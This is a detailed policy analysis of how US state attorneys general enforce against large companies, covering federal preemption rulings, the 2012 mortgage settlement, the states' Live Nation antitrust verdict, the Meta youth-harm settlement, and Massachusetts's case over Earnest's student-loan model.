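The states first lost more ground in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*. Michigan wanted Wachovia's mortgage subsidiary to register with the state and submit to its supervision. On 17 April 2007, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the bank, holding that the OCC supervised the bank's mortgage business whether the bank ran it directly or through a subsidiary. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds Federal Law Preempts State Regulation* lists Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Stevens and Scalia as the dissenters.

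*Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* concerned state enforcement against national banks. In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, asked several of these banks for lending data to check whether they were breaking the state's fair-lending laws, and implied that he would issue subpoenas if they refused. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him, and lower courts barred him from demanding the data or suing the banks to enforce those laws.

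On 29 June 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed half of that decision by five votes to four. The National Bank Act reserves "visitorial powers" over national banks largely to the federal government. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that these are powers of supervision, such as inspecting a bank's books at will, and don't include suing a bank for breaking the law. He wrote that under a rule that left state laws in force but stopped states from enforcing them, "the bark remains, but the bite does not." Justice Thomas and three other justices found the statute ambiguous and would have deferred to the OCC.

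New York's AG could therefore sue national banks but could not subpoena them on the office's own authority. This is a serious handicap because evidence of lending discrimination is mostly in the lender's records. An AG now had to draft a complaint that could survive a motion to dismiss before using the court's procedures to obtain those records. Scalia considered this a protection against "fishing expeditions". An AG who suspects that a national bank's credit algorithm is discriminatory therefore cannot use a civil investigative demand, the tool that would help most at the start of an investigation.

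Congress sided mostly with the states in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the CFPB. The act codified the *Cuomo* ruling and reversed *Watters*, so subsidiaries no longer shared a national bank's exemption. The National Consumer Law Center (2022) explains that the act also narrowed preemption, generally to state consumer finance laws that prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's powers. The OCC still reaffirmed its broad view of preemption afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking Law*.

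Dodd-Frank also gave AGs the power to sue under the Consumer Financial Protection Act. But under the U.S. Code's *Preservation of enforcement powers of States*, an AG may enforce the CFPB's rules against a national bank, but not the act itself. An AG's federal claims against the largest banks therefore depend on which rules the CFPB writes and keeps.

### Were state regulators really stricter?

A study of bank supervision suggests that states are more lenient than federal regulators, although they appear tougher in the mortgage story. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its home state's banking department and a federal agency (the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation). For many of these banks, the two take turns conducting examinations on a fixed schedule. The bank can't choose which one comes next, so a consistent difference between their ratings of the same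 bank reflects the examiners more than the bank.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare the examiners' confidential ratings. The version published in 2014 reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, even though both were applying identical rules. State supervisors then partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

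The leniency seems to have been a mistake in this case, though stricter supervision is not always better. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors. In the 2013 version, they found that a state's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe trouble at that bank later.

State regulators objected to the study, and one complained of bias to American Banker, which reported in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve system. Few outsiders can check the study because the ratings are confidential. This is a fair reason for some caution, but a fixed rotation leaves much less room for bias than an ordinary comparison of state and federal banks would.

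The reasons for the leniency matter most for AGs. The 2012 version of the paper suggested that industry influence over regulators partly explained the differences between states. By 2013, the paper found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" between regulators and banks, and pointed instead to concern for the local economy and differences in staff and money. Both problems can affect AGs. They may hesitate to damage a large local employer, and many have small budgets.

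The study is limited as evidence about AGs because it compared supervisors rather than lawyers who bring cases, and it measured judgments about whether banks were financially sound, not whether they treated customers fairly. The OCC also took no part in the rotation, because it supervises national banks. The study therefore cannot show that the OCC would have been stricter than the states on predatory mortgages, and the evidence from 2004 suggests that the OCC was not.

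The two sets of findings are consistent if state officials are toughest on out-of-state companies that harm local residents. A predatory lender based elsewhere hurts the state's own residents. When a weak local bank fails, federal deposit insurance covers much of the cost, but the state loses a lender and some jobs. This is only an inference, and Illinois joined the settlement with Household even though the company was based there. But it means that a federal agency's laxity is not enough reason to expect an AG to be strict, especially in the company's home state.

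### The joint settlement of 2012

After the crash, state and federal enforcers worked together. In autumn 2010 all 50 state AGs, the Justice Department, the Treasury, the federal housing department and state bank supervisors began investigating the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. The servicers' employees had routinely signed foreclosure documents without knowing whether they were correct, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

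On 9 February 2012 the federal government, the District of Columbia and every state except Oklahoma announced a $25 billion agreement with Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally. *About the National Mortgage Settlement* divides the total into $20 billion in consumer relief and $5 billion in other payments. According to *About the Servicing Settlements*, a federal court made the terms binding on 5 April, including the first nationwide standards for mortgage servicing. The CFPB's *What was the National Mortgage Settlement?* puts the relief at over $50 billion. This higher figure probably counts all relief at face value, whereas the agreement gave the banks only partial credit for some kinds.

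Unlike the earlier settlements, the joint action dealt with five major companies at once, set common standards for them, and took only about a year and a half from investigation to agreement. It also involved national banks, which AGs had struggled to reach before 2009. But it came late, since about two million American mortgages were already in foreclosure by December 2008, and rules for handling foreclosures properly could not undo the lending that had caused them. The action also doesn't show what AGs could have won alone, because the Justice Department and the housing department contributed investigations and federal claims of their own.

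## How the states went on against Live Nation after the Justice Department settled

A recent antitrust case separates state from federal work more clearly than the 2012 mortgage settlement did. In March 2026, the Justice Department and 39 states went to trial against the concert promoter Live Nation and its ticket-selling subsidiary, Ticketmaster. The department settled after a week, but most of the states continued before the same jury and won on every count. The case shows more directly than any other recent one what AGs can do once a federal partner leaves, although it did not involve AI.

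### From a joint suit to a verdict

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the complaint, Live Nation controlled about 60% of concert promotion at major US venues and 60 of the top 100 amphitheatres. Through Ticketmaster, it also controlled at least 80% of primary ticketing (the first sale of a ticket, not resale) at major concert venues. The plaintiffs alleged that it used each business to protect the others. They said that a venue that chose a rival ticket seller risked losing Live Nation's tours, and that an artist who wanted to play one of its large amphitheatres had to hire it as promoter. Antitrust lawyers call the second practice tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another.

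The Justice Department sued Live Nation in May 2024 with a coalition that grew to 39 states and the District of Columbia. They asked the court to make the company sell Ticketmaster. In February 2026 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the claims about concert promotion and venue booking but let the ticketing and amphitheatre claims go to trial. The trial opened in Manhattan on 2 March.

Live Nation and the department signed a binding preliminary agreement that Thursday evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation Reaches DOJ Settlement in Antitrust Case*. The deal became public on Monday 9 March and seemed to surprise even the federal trial lawyers. *DOJ deal with Live Nation throws antitrust trial into disarray* reports that one of them, David Dahlquist, said his team would have to study the term sheet before advising the court. The judge was angry at the late notice, according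 to Koenig (2026) in *AGs' Win Over Live Nation Leaves DOJ Watching From The Side*.

A senior Justice Department official told reporters that at least ten states would probably join the deal (OPB's *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case* (2026)), but only six did. Arkansas, Iowa, Mississippi, Nebraska, Oklahoma and South Dakota appear in the coalition's court papers from September 2025 but not in those from May 2026. The states that stayed included Texas and Florida, whose attorneys general are Republicans, as well as California and New York.

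Lawyers for some states first said they would seek a mistrial, according to Mondaq's *Live Nation Ticketmaster antitrust lawsuit settlement and what it means for competition*. A mistrial would have meant starting again with a new jury. Instead, the states used a short recess to hire Jeffrey Kessler, an antitrust trial lawyer at Winston & Strawn, to lead the case. The trial was due to restart the following week, according to an automated news summary by AllMind AI. Later court papers list Kessler's firm as counsel for New York alone, although he led the case for the whole coalition. This fits the pyramid that Dishman found in multistate actions, with New York again at the top.

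On 15 April, after about six weeks of trial and four days of deliberation, the jury found for the 33 remaining states and the District of Columbia. It decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing at major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised large amphitheatres and tied their use to its promotion services.

### The overcharge of $1.72 a ticket

The jury also found that Ticketmaster had overcharged buyers by $1.72 a ticket. The finding covers tickets sold from May 2020 through 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Historic Verdict in Live Nation/Ticketmaster Trial* (2026). It applies only to residents of 21 states and the District of Columbia, according to *A Look At The Court's Next Steps In Live Nation Antitrust Case* (Dintzer, Heaven and Alvarez, 2026). Some news reports say 22 states, apparently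 because they count the District as one. The other 12 states in the coalition get no share of this award, but they can ask for other relief, such as civil penalties.

The Clayton Act requires the court to triple antitrust damages, so each $1.72 overcharge becomes $5.16. Someone who bought four eligible tickets could receive $20.64. The total depends on how many tickets qualify, which the judge has yet to decide. Live Nation argues that the award covers only 257 venues, which account for a fifth of the tickets it sells, and puts the damages below $150 million before tripling. That would mean at most about 87 million eligible tickets and less than $450 million in tripled damages.

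Under the federal deal, Live Nation would pay $280 million into a fund for state claims and penalties. So even on the company's own figures, the states could receive considerably more than the federal deal offered, and civil penalties would be added to that. In September 2025 Live Nation agreed not to contest that the states were entitled to penalties if it lost, so it can now dispute only the amount.

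Dintzer, a former Justice Department trial lawyer, told Koenig that the states were "playing with house money", because Live Nation had already committed to the $280 million whatever the jury decided. If so, the federal settlement made continuing less risky for the states.

### The federal terms and the states' demands

The states have won a finding that Live Nation is liable and a figure for how much it overcharged, but the court has not yet ordered the company to change anything. The coalition's first list of proposed remedies, which the New York Attorney General (2026) filed on 21 May, goes much further than the federal deal on most points.

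| | Federal deal | States' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ticketmaster | Live Nation keeps it | Live Nation sells it, with limits on returning to ticketing |
| Exclusive ticketing contracts | New ones last four years at most | Limits or a ban on new long-term ones; no enforcement of exclusivity in old ones |
| Amphitheatres | Live Nation gives up booking agreements for 13 | Live Nation sells enough of them to end the monopoly |
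| Ticket fees | 15% cap on service fees at its amphitheatres | No cap |
| Money | $280 million fund | Damages, penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
| Oversight | Eight-year decree with a compliance monitor | New monitor with real-time access to company records |

Some accounts of the federal deal say that Live Nation must sell 13 venues. MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026) describes the 13 assets as exclusive booking agreements, a smaller concession than selling venues. The states put "divestiture" in quotation marks when they asked to investigate whether this part of the deal would work.

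The federal deal also has some strengths. It bans Live Nation from retaliating against venues that choose another ticket seller, and the company must pay $5 million for each violation. The deal covers concert promotion and venue booking, markets where the judge had already rejected the plaintiffs' claims. The states will find it hard to get relief in those markets because their verdict did not include them.

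### Is the federal deal faster?

After the verdict, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, congratulated the states but said those that settled had "got instant relief". The department made the same argument in court in June, citing the cost, delay and risk of finishing the trial and fighting appeals. Complete Music Update's *US Department Of Justice defends its Live Nation settlement* (2026) quotes the department's promise of "real reform today".

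The argument about risk is reasonable, because the department settled without knowing how the jury would decide, and a loss could have left the plaintiffs with nothing. Carl Hittinger, an antitrust lawyer in private practice, told Koenig that the states were "lucky they won".

The claim of instant relief has proved less accurate. Under the Tunney Act, a judge must decide whether a federal antitrust settlement is in the public interest before it becomes final. The department filed its explanation of the deal on 29 June, and the public had until 4 September to comment. *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge had still not ruled on 24 November, more than eight months after the announcement. The federal deal will probably still take effect well before any order the states win. Dintzer and colleagues do not expect the whole case to end before 2028.

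But a fast settlement helps less if its terms don't work, and the department has tried rules of conduct on Live Nation before. It let the company buy Ticketmaster in 2010 subject to a consent decree, then alleged in 2019 that Live Nation had not kept to it. The department's case list, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Ticketmaster Entertainment, Inc. and Live Nation Entertainment*, shows an amended decree in January 2020. The new deal would extend that decree again. AEG (2026), one of Live Nation's main rivals, wrote in a public comment to the department that it had seen the limits of both decrees at first hand. AEG would gain from a break-up, but the department did have to amend the first decree, which supports AEG's point.

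The federal deal may also delay the states. In their May filing, they asked to start gathering evidence on remedies during the Tunney Act review of the settlement, and warned that waiting would let the harm continue. Live Nation wanted the review to come first. On 3 June the judge sided with the company, so the states, which had refused to join the settlement, must wait for its review before they can start.

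### White House contacts and the court's review

The Tunney Act also requires a company to disclose its contacts with the government about a settlement. In June, Live Nation's lawyers told the court that President Trump and the company's chief executive, Michael Rapino, had talked about the lawsuit in February. The lawyers said the two had not discussed "substantive terms" (Neumeister, 2026, *Court filing reveals President Trump spoke to Live Nation CEO*). White House lawyers had also joined some of the negotiations with the Justice Department.

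The Wall Street Journal reported in August that there had been an Oval Office meeting before the settlement, according to The A.V. Club's *Trump reportedly handed a golden ticket to Ticketmaster*. Hindustan Times' *The Trump Intervention That Got the DOJ Off Live Nation’s Back* (2026) reports two White House meetings. In October, Live Nation amended its disclosure to confirm that Trump had briefly appeared at a meeting (King, 2026, *Live Nation Amends Trump DOJ Settlement Disclosure*).

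These contacts do not prove that the president set the terms, and the department may have reached the same deal for the reasons it gave in court. But Gail Slater, the Senate-confirmed head of the Antitrust Division, abruptly lost her job in February, the same month as the president's conversation with Rapino. A president cannot dismiss a state AG. Clopton saw this independence as the main advantage of having enforcers who answer to different political masters, and it mattered more here than any difference in expertise.

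The states have asked the judge for details of the negotiations and urged him to reject or modify the deal. The department replies that he must approve it if it falls within "the range of acceptability", even if he would have ordered something stronger. Judges normally defer to the department, so he will probably still approve it. But Christopher Renner, a former FTC lawyer, told Koenig that this case might be different. The judge also has an unusual reason to be sceptical, because he has already seen a jury find an illegal monopoly.

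### What remains before a remedy

Live Nation asked the judge on 21 May to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argues that he admitted prejudicial evidence and gave the jury wrong instructions. It also says that the states never proved economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*). In a separate motion, it asks the judge to exclude the testimony of the states' damages economist, which could also overturn the $1.72 finding.

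These motions threaten the verdict. Live Nation said in April that the court had noted that the company's arguments raised serious issues, as LI Life Politics' *AG Blasts ‘Harmful Monopolies’ by Ticketmaster, Live Nation* reports. Both sides have since sent the judge recent appeal rulings from other cases. The ruling Live Nation sent concerns how to define a market. If the judge decided that the states had defined theirs wrongly, the monopoly finding could be overturned.

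Houghton's tracker forecasts a decision before the end of 2026 and a non-jury trial on remedies as early as February 2027. The February date looks optimistic because, under the June order, the states cannot start gathering evidence on remedies until the judge has ruled on both the motions and the federal deal. They want company records on how to separate Ticketmaster's technology and staff from the rest of Live Nation, and could hardly collect and analyse these records in a few weeks. Live Nation also plans to appeal, and a court could suspend any break-up order in the meantime.

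If a break-up survives, it will reach further than the damages, which compensate only residents of some states. Live Nation cannot sell Ticketmaster in some states and keep it in others, so concertgoers would get any benefit from a sale even in the six states that settled and the 11 that never sued.

### What the states inherited

The states worked without federal lawyers for only the last five weeks of a case that took almost 23 months from complaint to verdict. By the start of those five weeks, the plaintiffs had defeated a motion to dismiss, partly survived a motion for summary judgment and chosen a jury. The Justice Department's list of court papers in the case shows that the federal and state plaintiffs filed joint briefs throughout. They also shared at least two expert witnesses, Nicholas Hill and Shannon Anderson. The department brought a decade and a half of experience dealing with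 Live Nation under the earlier decrees.

The states had hired their own damages economist, Rosa Abrantes-Metz, and another expert, Mathis Wagner, to address civil penalties, so their financial claims did not depend on the department staying in the case. State lawyers presumably also did some of the joint work, though outsiders cannot tell from a joint brief who wrote it.

The verdict is strong evidence that AGs can finish a large, complex case, but much weaker evidence that they can build one. The timing of the federal exit mattered a great deal because the states, as parties to the suit, already had the evidence that the plaintiffs had gathered. If the Justice Department had closed its investigation in 2023, the states would have had to find the witnesses, demand the documents and pay for the economic analysis themselves.

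AGs who want to take over a federal AI case may have a harder time than the states did against Live Nation. The FTC's October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI are part of an investigation to which no state is a party. If the commission dropped the investigation, an AG would have to persuade it to share what it had collected or ask the companies for everything again.

### Two cases where going on alone achieved less

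Live Nation makes the states' record in such cases look better than it is, because their win draws more attention to it. AGs also choose which cases to continue and presumably favour strong ones. In two earlier cases where states rejected a federal settlement, they did much worse.

The first was against Microsoft, which the Justice Department and a group of states sued in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. A trial judge ordered a break-up in 2000. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court upheld the central finding of illegal monopolisation but threw out the break-up order. The department, under a new administration, settled in November 2001. Nine states joined the settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia held out for tougher terms.

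Among other things, the holdouts wanted Microsoft to license a version of Windows without its bundled programs and to publish the code of its web browser. After a long hearing, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly rejected most of their demands in *New York v. Microsoft* (2002) and gave them a decree much like the federal one. Massachusetts appealed and lost in 2004. The states still gained something from staying involved. When much of the decree was about to expire, they asked for an extension, and in January 2008 the judge granted about two more years over the Justice Department's opposition.

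The Microsoft case is an awkward precedent for the Live Nation coalition. The states there also had a finding of illegal monopoly, which an appeals court had already upheld, but they gained little beyond the federal terms. Live Nation is likely to use the federal deal in the same way, arguing that opening Ticketmaster's technology to rivals makes a break-up unnecessary. Paul, Weiss notes that courts rarely order companies to sell businesses in cases about their conduct.

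In the other case, states tried to stop T-Mobile's $26 billion merger with Sprint. The Justice Department agreed in July 2019 to allow the merger if the companies sold Sprint's prepaid business and some of its spectrum to DISH, a satellite television company that was supposed to build a new national mobile network. Five states joined the settlement. New York and California led a group of 14 that went to trial to block it, partly because they doubted that DISH could or would build the network.

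The states lost in February 2020. In *New York v. Deutsche Telekom* (2020), Judge Victor Marrero found that DISH was likely to become a serious competitor, relying partly on DISH's commitments to federal regulators. The federal settlement therefore helped the companies defeat the states. The states' doubts proved justified in August 2025, when DISH's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell a large part of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to run its mobile service mainly on AT&T's network.

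Against Live Nation, the states could show a jury years of past conduct and ticket prices, whereas in the 2020 T-Mobile case they had to persuade a judge that a merger would harm customers. An AG suing over injuries a chatbot has already caused would be closer to the Live Nation case, while one trying to prevent a first disaster would have to show that harm was coming, as the states did with T-Mobile. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, told Koenig that cases about past conduct can bring in millions or even billions of dollars in damages, which gives states a reason to continue alone that they usually lack in merger cases.

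States can still win early rulings in a merger case. On 18 March 2026 eight AGs sued to stop the broadcaster Nexstar from buying its rival Tegna. The Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission closed their investigations without asking for any changes, and Nexstar completed the purchase the next day. On 17 April a federal judge in California ordered it to run Tegna as a separate business until the case ends. This time the AGs had no federal lawsuit to take over, but the television company DirecTV helped by bringing a parallel challenge.

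## The states' settlement with Meta over harm to children

The states built their case against Meta without a federal co-plaintiff, whereas they took over the Live Nation case when it was already at trial. On 26 August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with almost every state over harm to children and teenagers. It will pay at least $12 billion over ten years and must limit how long teenagers can use its apps. The AGs used ordinary consumer protection law to force design changes in a product that millions of children use, so the case is probably the best guide to what they could do about chatbots.

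### From a leak to a trial

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research, taken by former employee Frances Haugen, which found that Instagram made body image problems worse for some teenage girls. A group of AGs announced an investigation two months later. On 24 October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California. Nine other AGs filed their own suits, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

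In the joint suit, the AGs alleged under state UDAP laws that Meta had built features to keep young people on its apps and had misled the public about the dangers. They also alleged, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, that Meta had collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. The FTC could have joined the privacy claim but did not.

The deception claims let the states challenge Meta's design without proving that Instagram had made any particular child ill. At trial, for example, the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged children to close the app, even though very few children used it (OPB, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*, 2026).

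The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey pursued the consumer protection claims, and about two dozen other states joined them on children's privacy. Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026) reports that on 25 August the states showed a Meta designer a 2023 slide deck he had co-written about responding to regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The settlement reached Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers at six the next morning. The slide probably did not cause the settlement, because Meta's officers signed it on the day of that testimony and the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

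The states did not share the work equally. California's signature block in that motion lists 12 lawyers, while Maine, Delaware and Louisiana list one each. Signatures are weak evidence of who did what, but these fit the pyramid that Dishman found in multistate actions. Some AGs also relied on outside counsel. The private law firm Edelson represented the District of Columbia, New Hampshire, Puerto Rico, Utah and Vermont (Edelson 2026). The judge was handling the states' case alongside hundreds of suits by families and school districts, whose lawyers were also gathering evidence against Meta.

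Several news reports from that day say the deal still needed court approval. Gonzalez Rogers approved it within hours, and the judgment took effect on 27 August. She had asked whether teenagers could get around the new parental controls, and what would happen to those whose parents could not or would not supervise them, but she declined to prolong the litigation "for a tweak". The Tunney Act, which has held up the federal settlement with Live Nation, does not cover state settlements like this one. States outside the federal suit still need a court to enter their own judgments before Meta pays them.

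### What Meta has to change

Most of the product changes were not yet due in early December 2026. The deadlines below come from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

| Due | Change for users in the settling states |
|---|---|
| Late December 2026 | Pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use; option of a chronological feed |
| Late February 2027 | Two-hour daily limit; block from midnight to 6am; better detection of children under 13 |
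| Late August 2027 | Age checks covering every user |
| Late August 2028 | A model for spotting under-13s, run on all accounts |

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, and only a parent can raise it. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more do not count towards it, so teenagers can still watch long videos after reaching the limit. When the time runs out, Meta may not suggest switching to another of its apps. It must also hide the number of likes from teenagers and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

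These limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Katie Frugé, who runs a Baptist public policy group in Texas, warned in Baptist Standard's *CLC urges broader protections following Texas Meta settlement* that age checks are often easy to bypass. The agreement tries to address this by capping errors. If Meta uses its own method, it may mistake at most 14% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults after one year and 10% after two. Those teenagers could escape the limits. An accredited outside tester must check the method every year, and an independent auditor will report to the AGs.

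AGs cannot write regulations for social media companies, but in this settlement they obtained numerical standards and outside testing that a regulator might have required. An AI company could in principle agree to similar terms, such as a maximum rate at which its chatbot gives dangerous answers in a standard test. The parties would first have to agree on the test, and the Meta negotiations involved technical experts on all sides.

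The time limits last only five years unless Meta's main rivals adopt them too. If they don't, most children who are seven today will reach Instagram's minimum age of 13 after the limits have lapsed.

### Why the reported totals differ

Reports put the settlement at $16.7 billion to $18 billion and the number of attorneys general at 51 or 52. The agreement itself covers 51 jurisdictions: 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). The count of 52 includes Texas, which had not joined the multistate suit and settled separately on the same day for more than $1 billion, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

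The agreement guarantees $11.66 billion in payments over ten years, and another $5.02 billion depends on what Meta's rivals do, which together make up the $16.7 billion. Meta will also pay $75 million towards the states' legal costs and $459 million to settle older claims, unrelated to addictive design, that it shared Facebook users' data with third parties. This brings the total to between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion probably includes Texas.

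Meta pays the conditional money state by state. Before it pays a state, Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all adopt similar time limits and age checks there, whether by agreement, by law or voluntarily with an outside audit. Any of them with annual profits above $10 billion must usually also owe that state at least as much as Meta's conditional payments to it. In California, for example, such a company would have to owe about $662 million before Meta paid its own conditional $662 million. If the conditions are not met within the ten years, Meta keeps the money.

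If all three rivals adopt the limits, the rules for Meta's users also tighten to one hour a day on each app and a block from 10pm to 7am. The agreement makes this change conditional, although the Daily Journal reported that it would happen automatically after five years.

Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the extra payments would come due, since the other companies were not part of the case. The parties replied that various states were already suing those companies or pursuing legislation. The clause gives the states a $5 billion incentive to continue those efforts, but a single holdout can block the payment in any state, so $12 billion is a safer valuation of the deal. The clause also does little about AI, because the agreement does not count products that are mainly chatbots as new rivals.

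Even the guaranteed payments are small for Meta. They come to about $1.17 billion a year, which is less than two days of advertising revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when Meta earned $59.36 billion from ads. The states' lawyers had been aiming for about $200 billion, according to the Shopifreaks e-commerce blog post *Meta settles with the U.S. states for “maybe $18B”*. An opening demand is a poor guide to what a court would have awarded, and the states could have lost. But the money alone is unlikely to deter Meta, so the design changes are the more valuable part of the deal.

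### New Mexico and Florida

New Mexico and Florida are the only states outside both the main settlement and the Texas one. New Mexico sued Meta in state court in December 2023, after its investigators posed as children on Meta's apps and recorded the sexual material and approaches they received. The trial began on 9 February 2026, six months before the multistate one, according to CBS News. In March a jury found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law, which allows up to $5,000 for each violation (WTOP, *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*, 2026).

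A few weeks before the other states settled, the judge who heard the rest of the case found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million and change its apps, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The award is worth about $270 for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents. New Jersey, which helped lead the multistate case, will get between $55 and $79 a resident. At New Jersey's maximum rate, New Mexico would have received about $166 million. Ignoring legal costs, going alone would therefore pay more on average if New Mexico has more than a 30% chance of keeping the whole award. New Mexico also has a jury verdict and a judge's findings against Meta, which denies liability in its agreement with the settling states.

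The other states may have benefited as well. Meta had negotiated with them for two years without a deal, then reached one within weeks of its loss in New Mexico. In March it had also lost to an individual plaintiff in Los Angeles, where a jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube. These defeats probably made Meta willing to pay more, although the start of the federal trial would have put pressure on it anyway.

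Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join because he considered the terms too weak. Shopifreaks cites his refusal to support its complaint that the payment is trivial. That complaint is fair, but Florida has not yet shown that it can do better. Alabama, which had not joined the federal suit, announced a payment of $117 million, or about $23 a resident. At that rate Florida would have been due more than $500 million, so its own suit against Meta, also filed in 2023, would have to bring in more than that to beat the settlement. The agreement also does not cover Florida's teenagers, although Meta may find it simpler to give them the same limits as teenagers in other states.

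Texas also acted separately but settled on similar terms. It obtained a two-hour limit too, and its payment comes to a little over $32 a resident, close to California's guaranteed $39.

Suing separately therefore seems to have improved the result in one state out of three. New Mexico finished first, using different evidence in a different court, which is the kind of diversity Clopton thought a second enforcer needed. The Texas and Florida cases have so far mainly added lawsuits, but have done little harm, since Texas's terms broadly match the others'. A company facing fifty such cases would have a much stronger complaint about duplication than Meta does.

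### What the FTC did, and how long the states took

The FTC pursued Meta in other ways during the same years. It had sued in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but a judge ruled for Meta in November 2025. In May 2023 the agency proposed tightening a 2020 privacy order, which had come with a $5 billion penalty, to ban Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta challenged the agency's power to do this, and the proposal was still pending when Lina Khan left as FTC chair in January 2025. The FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots also covers Meta.

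The AGs sued Meta in 2023, when the FTC was unusually aggressive towards large technology companies, so the case was not a response to the federal withdrawal. It is better evidence for Landau's argument about redundancy, because the states' approach worked while one federal case failed and a federal proposal stalled.

But it was slow. Measured from the leak of September 2021, the stages were:

- two months until the AGs announced an investigation
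- 23 months until they sued
- 34 months until the judgment
- six months until the daily limit and night block are due

The first binding restriction came almost five years after clear public evidence of harm, and the main limits on use will come after nearly five and a half. Everyone who was 13 when the research leaked will be an adult by then. Counting from 2021 also favors the enforcers, since some of Facebook's internal research dated from 2019.

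Meta had already introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024. These muted notifications overnight and reminded teenagers to leave the app after an hour. The lawsuits may have encouraged this change, but teenagers could ignore the reminders, and Meta could have withdrawn them.

Some of the delay came from the size of the case, but New Mexico, a smaller state acting alone, was only somewhat faster. Its case took about 27 months from complaint to verdict, and the order is now going to appeal. Consumer AI products change much more in that time than Instagram did. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year after the attorneys general began investigating Instagram, and several states had sued over ChatGPT before Meta's deadline for the two-hour limit.

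## Small state cases on AI in lending, hospitals and rents

Dozens of states pursued the large, famous companies Live Nation and Meta. Most AI products come from smaller firms, and the people they harm may never find out. Some AGs have taken on such products with laws that do not mention AI. Massachusetts settled with a student lender over its scoring model, and Texas with a company that sells AI software to hospitals. A group of states settled with landlords over their use of RealPage's rent-setting software.

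### Earnest's model for student loans

Earnest, a lender based in Oakland, California, uses models to decide who gets a student loan and at what interest rate. Its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes a three-stage process. The first two stages applied "knockout rules", thresholds that an applicant had to meet to continue, and the third produced a risk score.

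Until September 2017, Earnest scored applicants for student loan refinancing partly on the average default rate of borrowers from their college, which the US Department of Education publishes. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different offers because they had gone to different colleges. Massachusetts alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, but did not allege that anyone at Earnest had intended it. The state and Earnest settled on 10 July 2025, less than three months after President Trump told federal agencies to give such disparate-impact claims low priority.

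Earnest's original model was a simple one in which staff chose the variables and their weights by hand. The state alleged that they had no firm procedure for checking whether a variable predicted default. Earnest then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, so any bias in those decisions could carry over.

Until June 2023, a knockout rule also rejected every applicant who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. Federal law entitles rejected applicants to the specific reasons, but Earnest's employees had to pick them from a drop-down menu that at times left out factors such as the college's default rate. An applicant rejected because of their college might not have learned this from the rejection letter, and so might not have known to complain.

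AGs have no direct right to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so Massachusetts treated a breach of that act as an unfair practice under its own consumer protection law. It also alleged that Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact was itself unfair or deceptive. This second theory could matter more in future because it does not depend on the CFPB's reading of federal law and lets a state act before anyone has identified a victim. The FTC gave up a case with no identified victim when it cancelled the Rytr order. Earnest denied the allegations and settled, so no court has ruled on Massachusetts's theory.

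Earnest paid $2.5 million to the state, which may pass some of it on to borrowers but does not have to. The company must also:

- test its lending models and knockout rules for discrimination every year, and again after events such as a model update
- keep an inventory of its models, with the data and parameters behind each
- use interpretable models, so that it can give rejected applicants accurate reasons
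- stop using a college's default rate or ranking in any model

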